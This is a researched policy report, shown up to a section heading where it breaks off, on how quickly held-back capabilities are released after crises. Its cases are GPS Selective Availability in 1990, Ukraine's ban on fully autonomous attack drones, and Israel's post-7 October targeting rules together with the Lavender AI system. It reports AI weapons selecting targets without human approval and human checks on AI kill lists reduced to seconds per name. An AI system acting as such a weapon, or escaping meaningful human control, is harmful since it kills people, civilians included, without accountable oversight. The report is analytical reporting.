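# How Fast Held-Back AI Capabilities Are Switched On After a Crisis

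## What is a held-back capability, and how is the delay measured?

A held-back capability already works and could be used, but a policy keeps it out of use. Such a policy, called a restraint, may be a law, a licence, a contract term or a company's public promise. Armies restrain weapons, medicines agencies restrain unapproved drugs, trade ministries restrain exports, and in recent years the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) have restrained some of their own models. Restraints that have held for years sometimes give way within days of a shock, meaning a dated event, such as an invasion or an epidemic, that raises the perceived disadvantages of keeping them. Others outlast the shock. The delay between a shock and the end of a restraint matters to anyone who relies on the restraint for safety or wants it gone, and measuring that delay requires care in defining what is being timed.

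### Policy or technology?

A case counts as a held-back capability if the same capability already worked before the shock and only a decision had to change before people could use it.

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its position, was neither finished nor closed to civilians in 1983, although many histories say a president opened it to them that year. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. Fifteen days later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it became operational, which it expected in 1988. Weeden (2025), a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, found no directive behind the announcement that changed anything. The memo that founded the programme in 1973 had already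 provided for civil users, and the Department of Defense had announced a policy of civil access in 1981, so there was no restraint to lift. Engineers were also still building and launching satellites, and the government declared the civilian service ready only in December 1993, according to *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995). It would therefore be a mistake to count this case as a permission granted in fifteen days and then left unused for a decade.

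Apart from policy, a capability may be missing because the technology is incomplete, factories cannot make enough of it, nobody will pay for it, or nobody wants it yet. GPS faced all of these obstacles. In 1979, a $500 million budget cut led planners to shrink the intended constellation from 24 satellites to 18 (they later reversed this), and according to Pace and colleagues, the commercial market barely existed a few years before the Gulf War. Most real cases mix policy with other causes. An autonomous drone may need both a rule change and a cheap enough processor, and a vaccine needs trial data as well as an authorization. A capability was held back only to the extent that people would have used it more the next morning if the policy had vanished overnight and everything else had stayed the same.

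### Three delays

The time between a shock and routine use of a held-back capability has three parts. The permission delay runs from the shock to the decision that allows use, the fielding delay from that decision to the first real use, and the scaling delay from first use to routine use. Strictly speaking, a restraint accounts only for the permission delay. A minister or chief executive can shorten that delay with a signature, but the fielding delay depends on whoever must install or adapt the capability, and the scaling delay depends on factories, training and money.

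The clearest example on record also comes from GPS, and in this case the restraint really existed. A GPS satellite broadcasts the time. A receiver compares this with the time the signal arrives, multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and uses four such distances to work out its position. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a clock error of 100 nanoseconds throws the distance off by 30 metres. Under Selective Availability, the US military introduced such errors on purpose by making the satellite clocks jitter. It could also broadcast slightly false orbits. Receivers with military decryption keys removed the errors. Everyone else could expect a position accurate to about 100 metres, compared with about 30 metres without the interference.

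According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers had expected the civilian signal to be accurate only to 100 metres. Tests of the first satellites showed that it was much better, and a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the late 1970s recommended limiting civilians to between 300 and 500 metres. The government settled on 100 metres in 1983 and activated Selective Availability, which degraded the civilian signal, on 25 March 1990. The limit was clearly a policy choice, since the more accurate signal already existed.

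### Selective Availability in the Gulf crisis

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. American forces deployed to the region with few military GPS receivers, and the civilian receivers they could buy were affected by an error that their own government added to the signal. According to the National Research Council, this shortage was the reason for the decision to set the error to zero, which was made at the level of the President or the Secretary of Defense.

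Allan, Granveaud and colleagues, who had no part in the decision, saw the jitter in their data while using GPS to compare atomic clocks in Boulder, Washington and Paris. Their paper, *GPS Time Transfer with Implementation of Selective Availability*, reports that it began on 25 March and stopped on 10 August, eight days after the invasion. Official papers from 2000, including *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, put the change in September 1990 instead, which would make the permission delay between 30 and 59 days. The laboratories' date deserves more trust because they recorded the signal itself within months of the event, and Pace and colleagues also give August. A formal order in September may have confirmed what the operators had already done.

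The same measurements show that the jitter had also stopped from 24 to 30 June and from 8 to 14 July, before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The operators were evidently in the habit of switching it off, so 10 August could have been the start of another pause that the war happened to prolong. The dates alone cannot settle this, but both 1995 studies attribute the change to the war and to the lack of military receivers. The earlier pauses do help explain the speed of the August change, because the operators already had a procedure for it.

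The fielding delay was close to nothing. Operators end the degradation by commanding the satellites to set a value to zero, as *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*, another official paper from 2000, explains, and a receiver already in a soldier's hand needs no modification to benefit. (If only combat counts as real use, the delay stretches to the start of the air campaign on 17 January 1991, but then one is timing the war.)

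Scaling took longer because it needed hardware. The Pentagon turned to two commercial manufacturers. Pace and colleagues report that Trimble Navigation sold it 10,000 receivers and Magellan Systems 3,000. Some units ordered receivers directly from the manufacturers, and soldiers attached them to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels, sometimes with tape. Close to 90 percent of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial models. The military must have reached that share before the fighting ended on 28 February 1991, so scaling took at most six and a half months.

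Even here, policy was only one of the limits. Only 16 of the planned 24 satellites were working, which gave three-dimensional positions in the Gulf for 18 hours a day, and a policy change could not supply the other eight. The restriction was also incomplete, because Selective Availability applied only to the newer satellites. In 1990, Allan and colleagues counted six older ones still broadcasting an undegraded signal.

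The military restored the error on 1 July 1991, four months after the fighting stopped. It set the error to zero again for the first operations in Haiti in 1994, again because it was short of military receivers, and later restored it.

### Why one figure for speed misleads

In 1995, before Selective Availability ended permanently, the National Research Council recommended setting its error to zero immediately. The Council's committee argued that the restraint no longer denied an enemy much, because of differential GPS. In that method, a station at a known location measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. Such a station takes less than an hour to install. Pace and colleagues, writing the same year, found no compelling reason either to keep the restraint in peacetime or to drop it, and advised against dropping it without warning. The best argument they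 reported for keeping it was that a government that had let the world depend on the better signal would find it politically hard to take it away, even in a war.

In March 1996, after nearly a year of argument between departments, the Clinton administration announced that it would end the practice within ten years. It ended a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on the night of 1 May 2000, almost six years before the deadline. Weeden writes that this surprised many in the government. *Data From the First Week* reports that the radius of the circle containing 95 percent of position readings at a monitoring station in Kentucky shrank from 45.0 metres to 6.3.

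How fast, then, did the United States release the accurate signal? The same restraint yields all of these answers:

| From | To | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Jitter stops, 10 August 1990 | 8 days |
| Jitter stops, 10 August 1990 | Ground offensive, 24 February 1991, with mostly commercial receivers | 198 days |
| End of fighting, 28 February 1991 | Error restored, 1 July 1991 | 123 days |
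| Decision to end the practice within ten years, March 1996 | Practice ends, May 2000 | About 4 years |

An average of these delays would not describe any of them. Taking the eight days as the speed of the whole process would lead someone to expect an army to be using a new capability routinely in little more than a week. The rule was lifted within the first two weeks, but the troops then had to wait for receivers to be delivered, so someone who noticed only that commercial receivers were everywhere by February 1991 might conclude that the rule had held for half a year.

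Leaving out restraints that have not ended makes restraints look weaker than they are. This bias is easy to introduce because people remember the restraints that collapsed and seldom list the ones that held. In December 1995, for example, Selective Availability was still in force, with no date set for its end. Statisticians would call this a censored case, because an observer who stopped then would know only that the restraint lasted longer than the time observed.

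### Emergencies, rivals and erosion

Selective Availability ended twice, for different reasons, so the delay has to be measured from a different kind of starting point each time. The trigger in 1990 was an emergency, which has a date, so the permission delay is well defined. The reason for lifting the restraint also ends with the emergency, and the return of the error in July 1991 fits that pattern.

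No shock preceded the removal of the deliberate GPS error in 2000. The restraint had been eroding almost from the start. Within months of the error's introduction, Allan and colleagues completely cancelled its effect on their clock comparisons by having two laboratories observe the same satellite at the same second and subtracting one reading from the other. By the mid-1990s the Department of Transportation was developing a satellite service to correct the error across the United States, which Weeden describes as one federal agency running a programme to undo another's. The official explanation in 2000 cited the spread of differential GPS and the military's commitment to develop ways of denying the signal in one region at a time. Because this kind of erosion has no starting date, we cannot compute a permission delay for it. We can instead estimate a hazard rate, the chance per year (or per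 month) that a restraint still in force ends.

Erosion also seems harder to reverse. The attacks of 11 September 2001 might have brought the restraint back, but six days later the government announced that it had not used Selective Availability since May 2000 and that its policy had not changed. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, which would make the decision of 2000 permanent, according to its history page, *Selective Availability*. Pace and colleagues seem to have been right to warn about dependence, although by 2001 the military also expected to have regional jamming as a substitute.

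A rival's move is a separate trigger. One party drops a restraint, or never adopts it, and the other concludes that its own restraint is now a disadvantage and no longer protects anything. GPS is only a weak example. The Russian system, GLONASS, did not degrade its civilian signal, and the European Union began its own system, Galileo, in 1999. Weeden describes an American hope that a good free service would discourage competitors. Yet the official reasons given in 2000 do not include Galileo, and governments do not always admit that a competitor influenced them. When the evidence is this thin, the rival should count as a possible influence, not as the cause. This difficulty is general, because a rival's move often becomes known late or only by rumour, and what matters is when the restrained party comes to believe the rival has acted.

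### Restraints on AI

Most of these AI restraints are voluntary, meaning that the law didn't require the maker to adopt them and the maker can change them on its own. They take three forms. Limits on use bar customers who have the model from using it for certain purposes, such as weapons or surveillance. Limits on access keep most people from using the model at all, as when a company gives its strongest hacking model only to chosen organizations. Under a promise to pause, a company commits to stop training or releasing models if some danger sign appears.

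Selective Availability limited access to accurate GPS. Holders of the key got full accuracy, and everyone else got a degraded signal. A restricted AI model is very similar, since it already runs for some users and a change of permissions could open it to others. But the company may lack the computing capacity to serve them, in which case a shortage explains part of what looks like caution. A limit on use counts as a held-back capability only if the model can already do the forbidden task, without the customer first having to adapt it or build other equipment around it.

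If a company promises to pause by withholding a finished model, that model is a held-back capability like any other. If it promises not to train the model, there is nothing yet to switch on. Researchers can still measure how long the promise lasts after a shock, but the fielding delay that follows will include the months spent building the model.

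## How far did the war in Ukraine loosen limits on autonomous drones?

The war in Ukraine has been a far longer and deadlier shock than Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but it has not yet produced a decision on autonomous weapons comparable to the United States switching off its deliberate GPS error eight days after that invasion. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By the end of 2024 Ukrainian troops were using drones that steer themselves onto a target, and by the summer of 2026 both armies were testing drones that also choose the target. Yet there is no sign in news reports up to 24 November 2026, 57 months after the invasion, that Ukraine has dropped its requirement that a person decide on each attack. For most of that time the technology was not good enough to replace that person, so the rule probably explains only a small part of the delay.

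### Why jamming rewards each step

Many of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap and steered by a pilot watching live video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. A jammer drowns them out by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies, which leaves the drone without a pilot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, based its report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The report covers the war to the end of 2024. Interviewees described portable Russian jammers that protect a tank or a gun out to about 200 or 300 metres, and large stations with powerful generators that cover much wider areas.

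A portable jammer disrupts only the end of the flight, so that is the only part the drone needs to manage by itself. With this last-mile autonomy, a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself onto it. When using a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. By the end of 2024, recognition software worked at about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres earlier, so a pilot could lock on well before the drone reached the jammer. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in eleven seconds, and it no longer needs the pilot during that time. The same method helps when a hill blocks the signal, or when the video arrives two or three seconds late and the target is moving.

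Wide-area jamming can cut the link between drone and pilot before the pilot has seen any target. The VGI-9, another widely used guidance kit, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. Long-range drones cross a belt of jamming some 60 kilometres wide along the border by comparing camera pictures with stored satellite images, which lets them work out their position without GPS.

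A drone with no link to its pilot can find a target using automatic target recognition, in which a neural network trained on pictures of military equipment detects an object, classifies it as a tank or a car, and follows it. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, which is also the definition in the US military's Directive 3000.09. Removing the approval step takes little extra software, since a drone that already recognises tanks and can steer onto one needs only an instruction to attack. Making the drone reliable without that step is much harder, because no person checks whether the tank is real or an inflatable decoy.

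Ukraine also has reasons other than jamming to make drones autonomous. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, *The New York Times*, 2026) reports that Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to move them out of direct combat, and that drone pilots have become prime targets. But there are ways to resist jamming without autonomy. Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and others use radios that switch frequencies. Skydio, an American manufacturer, sent Ukraine an older model that used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming. Its teams then visited the country more than 30 times and used what they learned to build a more resistant model. These remedies keep the pilot in control, and each one that works weakens the case for autonomy.

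### Hit rates and the share of guided drones

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without machine guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. A 12 percent success rate works out to an average of about eight drones per hit, and a 75 percent rate to about 1.3. This fits another estimate from the same research, that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

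These figures come from people who use or sell the equipment, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. Crews also count hits generously. The guidance brings the drone within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. The improvement is closer to a doubling for the best pilots. Ordinary crews gain the most, because they can learn the guided mode in half an hour to a day.

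Very few drones carried such guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones its industry built that year. The real share may have been higher, because dozens of manufacturers were already fitting The Fourth Law's $50 to $100 module, possibly to some drones outside that purchase. By August 2026 drones were using machine vision at scale for the final approach, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's summary of Kramer's investigation.

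Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, have advanced further. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* credits them with nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills and with success rates as high as 95 percent when AI assists, though the 95 percent figure is evidently a best case. Because interceptors target machines against an open sky, mistakes are rarer and less serious than they are on the ground.

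### The test of the ten quadcopters

A claim emerged on 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had let drones attack targets without human control two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who builds drones in Ukraine, told Matthew Sparkes of *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in "Terminator mode", set to attack whatever they recognised in a given area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Their crew programmed them before launch and then had no contact with them, not even video.

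There was no video, so the only evidence of the result came from ordinary drones that operators flew over the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy says they found that "a couple of soldiers" and one truck had been hit. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the toll as two Russian soldiers killed and calls this a confirmation, which overstates the evidence because the claim came from Kokhanovskyy himself. In August UNITED24 Media still described his statements as the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons had killed soldiers, and Kyiv had not confirmed them.

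AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* dates the test only to 2024. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places it around the middle of that year, near Chasiv Yar. Others place it near Bakhmut, but Chasiv Yar is just west of there, so they probably mean the same place. If Mako's date is right, the test took place about 28 months after the invasion.

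The story seems plausible, although CSIS concluded at about that time, after interviewing many of the people most likely to know, that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. CSIS also described a Ukrainian company, ZIR System, that was developing drones to find and attack targets within a set zone, using missions uploaded before launch and no radio. So a crude version of Terminator mode was within reach in 2024, and the interviewers could easily have missed a single small test.

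The inspection flights are weak evidence for what the drones did. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and pictures taken later cannot prove which weapon hit a truck or whether the software had recognised it. Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, two soldiers and a truck account for at most three of the ten drones, unless the others hit things the inspectors did not find. This is well below the 70 to 80 percent that crews report when a person chooses the target. Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should change its rules, and he has a commercial interest because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step.

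He told *New Scientist* that his company had not repeated the trial. Even if his account is true, it shows that somebody could do this in 2024, not that the Ukrainian army decided to fight this way.

### What does Ukraine forbid?

Ukraine's limit on full autonomy is harder to identify than the GPS error, which anyone with a suitable receiver could measure. According to UNITED24 Media, Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of interception. But the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, and CSIS had earlier found no definition of the term in Ukrainian law or policy. The article's two claims can both be true if the ministry has told its units how to use drones but has never set out which autonomous weapons Ukraine may build and field.

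Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of interception. This can hardly be right as worded, since it would outlaw the last-mile guidance systems that Ukraine buys by the thousand. The ban presumably applies to choosing the target and still allows AI to steer the drone. Mako cites no order by name, number or date.

The closest thing to a written rule is *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet of recommendations from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. Two legal scholars wrote it with two legal officers from the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, and the Defence Ministry's legal department advised them. Its main provision on autonomous systems is that humans must keep meaningful control over the decision to attack, including both the choice of target and the moment of the strike.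 The booklet also advises against using such systems in densely populated areas except out of unavoidable military necessity, and recommends a legal review and a test of the self-destruct mechanism before a system enters combat.

Under the recommendations, an autonomous drone that loses its link should automatically return, shut down or destroy itself. This is hard to reconcile with the main advantage of autonomous drones, which is that they can work without a link. A checklist at the back also requires the operator to keep the final decision on the attack, and forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every item or a senior commander has decided to go ahead. Read literally, this allows a commander to waive human control. A binding order may well be stricter than these recommendations.

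None of these accounts dates the ban, so the 2024 test may have broken it, used an exemption from it, or come before it. There is also no sign that the ban existed before the war. Ukraine may have adopted it during the war, when it first had a capability to restrict. The time since the February 2022 invasion is therefore only a rough upper limit on how long the ban has been under pressure.

In practice, the ban allows tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told Kramer in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested entirely autonomous targeting. According to Meduza, the Ukrainian military was running these tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* reported that, around March 2026, the armed forces had approved a general concept for using AI and formed units to try it out in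 combat. Ukraine in 2026 therefore appears to forbid routine use of fully autonomous weapons while the state itself experiments with them.

### The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia

Russia has gone further. On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russian forces in Zaporizhzhia had begun using large numbers of an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap attack drone shaped like a model aeroplane. He warned that drone detectors no longer protect anyone, according to Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. These detectors work by picking up radio signals, which this drone apparently doesn't send.

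Three days later one of these drones flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it had then picked its own target there, most likely a propane tank.

They worked this out from the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so that flew together on 6 July was transmitting, so nobody could have been steering them by radio. In the wreckage investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars and that can analyse video on board. The data on it was not encrypted, and officials said they could see stored pictures of the terrain, for navigation,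 and code listing the kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

The missing antenna is not proof of autonomous AI, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The Nvidia computer is not conclusive either. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. But her study describes the same type of computer aboard the Vector, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence has found one in a Russian cruise missile. The code is better evidence because it lists targets.

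Only the Ukrainian side has described that code. Nvidia confirmed only the make of the computer, which is all it could confirm from photographs. The photographs show modules from two other drones that failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone crashed on the way in, so nobody saw it hit the target it had supposedly selected. It is reasonable to believe that Russia built these drones to choose targets, but we can only guess whether this one had chosen a target before it hit the wall.

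The case is also on the boundary between two definitions. A person chose the petrol station and the machine chose the tank, so one could call this last-mile autonomy with a very large target. But a pilot who locks onto a truck has just seen it. In Zaporizhzhia nobody looked at the scene between the launch and the explosion, so nobody could notice a young woman running away.

These were probably not Russia's first such weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, written about four years into the war, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Much as in Zaporizhzhia, the reasoning is that Ukrainian engineers found a computer but no parts that would let an operator steer. Analysts could also draw on the drones' behaviour, including groups that appeared to coordinate using markings painted on each other, though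 this evidence too comes largely from Ukrainian observation.

### Is human control already nominal?

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He argued that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine, which is faster and seems more authoritative. In his view, an operator who correctly agrees with the software makes everyone happy, while correctly disagreeing changes nothing in the larger scheme, so over time people would stop disagreeing.

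Some evidence from the front supports him. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more", 2026), a speaker is delighted that the AI sees the target from a kilometre away and guides the drone in, even though the pilot may not see it. A pilot who cannot see the target has to trust the software when approving the attack. Ukrainian brigades also have drones that no longer need a pilot at every stage. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

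The other view is that the rule still affects how drones are used. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reported that Ukrainian soldiers were still saying in October 2026 that humans decide whether to attack. With ordinary last-mile guidance, the pilot does make that decision. The pilot searches, finds a vehicle and locks on, and can still adjust the drone's path while the link lasts. This differs from launching ten drones to kill whatever they recognise. Only one Ukrainian company is known to have claimed such a launch, and the company says it did so once.

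Hoskins's argument is about how well people judge, and it could be entirely correct even if the rule is still in force. A tired pilot who accepts every box the software draws is a poor safeguard. But the pilot must still send each drone at a particular target, and the army needs a pilot for each attack, which limits how many attacks it can make. A fully autonomous weapon removes that limit. This report tracks when restraints give way, and by that measure the rule has held in routine use, even if it protects civilians less than its wording suggests.

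This conclusion is tentative because breaches are hard to detect. As Mako writes in Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. The public learned of the claimed 2024 test about two years later, and only because a manufacturer chose to talk about it. If other units did the same in 2025 or 2026, outsiders might not know yet.

### How much of the delay was policy?

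Counting from the invasion, the main steps came at these times:

| Step | Date | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine begins buying drones with AI guidance in quantity | 2024 | 22 to 34 |
| Claimed test of ten fully autonomous quadcopters | About mid-2024 | About 28 |
| Probable Russian use of the fully autonomous V2U | By early 2026 | 48 or fewer |
| Russia begins testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia | May 2026 | About 51 |
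| Reported mass use of the autonomous Molniya | 3 July 2026 | 52 |
| Ukraine permits routine use of full autonomy | Not reported by 24 November 2026 | More than 57 |

The last row is a censored case, but the rule does not account for all 57 months. CSIS names immature technology as the main reason the battlefield had no autonomy in the years up to 2024. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software lost fast or camouflaged targets and mistook decoys for tanks. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines by remote control.

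Ukraine did not forbid last-mile autonomy, yet it spread slowly. It was expected to multiply the hit rate several times for $50 to $100 a drone, but the 2024 purchase covered only about one drone in 200. Some drones needed digital cameras instead of analogue ones. ZIR's engineers took several weeks to a month to fit their kit to a new model, and the military had to write standards before it could buy in bulk. If a permitted and popular technology spread this slowly, a forbidden and less reliable one would not have spread quickly even without the ban.

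How long policy alone has held back full autonomy depends on when the technology was ready. If the 2024 test proved that it worked, the delay is up to 29 months, about half the period. Counting from probable use of the V2U gives nine months or more, and counting from reported mass use by Russia gives less than five. The shorter estimates are more credible, because a test that accounts for three drones out of ten hardly demonstrates a working weapon. Even in September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN (УНН), reported that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

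Readiness also depends on how many mistakes an army will accept. In Zaporizhzhia the Molniya missed its target and killed three civilians, and local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps. An army that tolerates such results can call the technology ready sooner than one that has promised to distinguish soldiers from bystanders. Part of Ukraine's apparent technical delay therefore comes from its standard of accuracy, which is a kind of policy. We can't tell from the length of the delay how much is technical and how much is policy.

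Pressure on the rule is growing. The Ukrainian cabinet has allowed developers to train drone AI on combat data to speed up autonomous systems, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, told a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv that the future of the battlefield depends on automated decision-making, as Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026) reported. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. But on 24 November, experts at the German parliament warned that autonomous attack drones risk breaking humanitarian law, according to Главком's *Німецькі експерти поставили під сумнів законність застосування дронів зі ШІ* (2026).

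Almost five months after Russia's reported mass use of autonomous drones, there was no report that Ukraine had dropped its own restraint, though a rival's move of this kind might persuade it to. Last-mile guidance may have helped keep the ban in place, since it delivers most of the military benefit while a person still chooses the target. If the ministry lifted the ban, the few units with drones like the Bumblebee could probably send them out without pilots the same day, but most of the army would still lack a drone that can reliably tell a real tank from an inflatable decoy.

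## How fast did Israel and the United States change their targeting rules?

Israel loosened its targeting rules within hours of being attacked, whereas Ukraine has officially kept a person in charge of each attack through more than four and a half years of war. On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. The same day, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers risk many more civilian lives in a single strike. About two weeks later, according to Israeli intelligence officers, it also let staff rely on Lavender, a computer system that picks out suspected militants. The United States faced no comparable attack when it set out to revise its policy on autonomous weapons in 2026, and six months after the president ordered a new text, there was no public sign of one.

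### The order of 7 October

Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli order comes from a *New York Times* investigation published on 26 December 2024. According to a Reuters summary in Country News, its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 people who had helped select and vet targets. ThePrint's copy of that summary, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, reports that immediately after the attack mid-ranking officers received authority to strike a wide range of military targets even where up to 20 civilians might die. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties and supplied data to the *Times*, places the change "in the hours after" the attack. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* describes a loosening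 over several weeks, which is consistent with the other accounts if further orders followed the first.

The ceiling on civilian deaths determined whom the air force could attack, and where. A junior fighter is easiest to find at home, but relatives and neighbours are usually there too. Previously, the military generally had to wait until he was alone outside, but the new order let it bomb the house. The Jerusalem Post reports that mid-ranking officers had never had this much freedom, and that in earlier wars with Hamas the air force could strike only if it expected no civilian casualties. Civilians did die in those wars, so either the forecasts were often wrong or the rule had exceptions. Dawn reports that the military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger in a day. Without it, a hundred strikes at the new ceiling could endanger 2,000 civilians in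 one day.

There was almost no fielding delay, because the aircraft, bombs and crews were ready. Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks (Nirman, 2024, *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7*). By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets, or over 300 a day (OPB, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*). Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These totals cannot isolate the effect of the order, since Israel would have bombed heavily after such an attack under almost any rules. But the old practice had ruled out strikes that knowingly endangered 15 or 20 people to kill one junior fighter.

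### Two weeks to rely on Lavender

Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) pieced together how it probably works from a book and a presentation by Israeli officers. The developers start with people the military already suspects. An algorithm looks for traits these people share, then searches the rest of the population for others who have them. Suspicious traits may include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. They can lengthen the list by lowering this threshold, but that leads to more mistakes.

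The software already existed. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described such a tool and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was Lavender or something built on the same technology. If the later accounts are right, the military had held back permission to act on the list without properly checking each name.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described the change to +972, an Israeli magazine, which published their accounts in April 2024. iSideWith, a political quiz site, reproduces a passage in which the officers say Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, around 21 October, when the army approved adopting its lists automatically. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation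 with Hamas 90 percent of the time. Ynetnews also reports that extensive use followed a sample check with a 90 percent result.

Before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays *The Guardian*'s interviews with the same circle of sources. An extract in Longreads (2024) describes one officer who, after the approval, spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was male. At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could check them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The human check therefore no longer did much to limit the number of attacks, although a person still approved each one.

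A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points. If the error rate was 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. But the estimate holds only for the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Staff could also check Lavender's results only against other intelligence, which may have been wrong too. Affiliation is also a loose standard, and the officers acknowledged that the system sometimes marked people with only a slight connection to a militant group.

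The order of 7 October made Lavender's list far more dangerous. According to Fortune (2024), +972's sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative that Lavender marked. Another tool, which the military calls "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. Operators could use the alerts to time the strikes that the order permitted.

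### What the Israeli military denies

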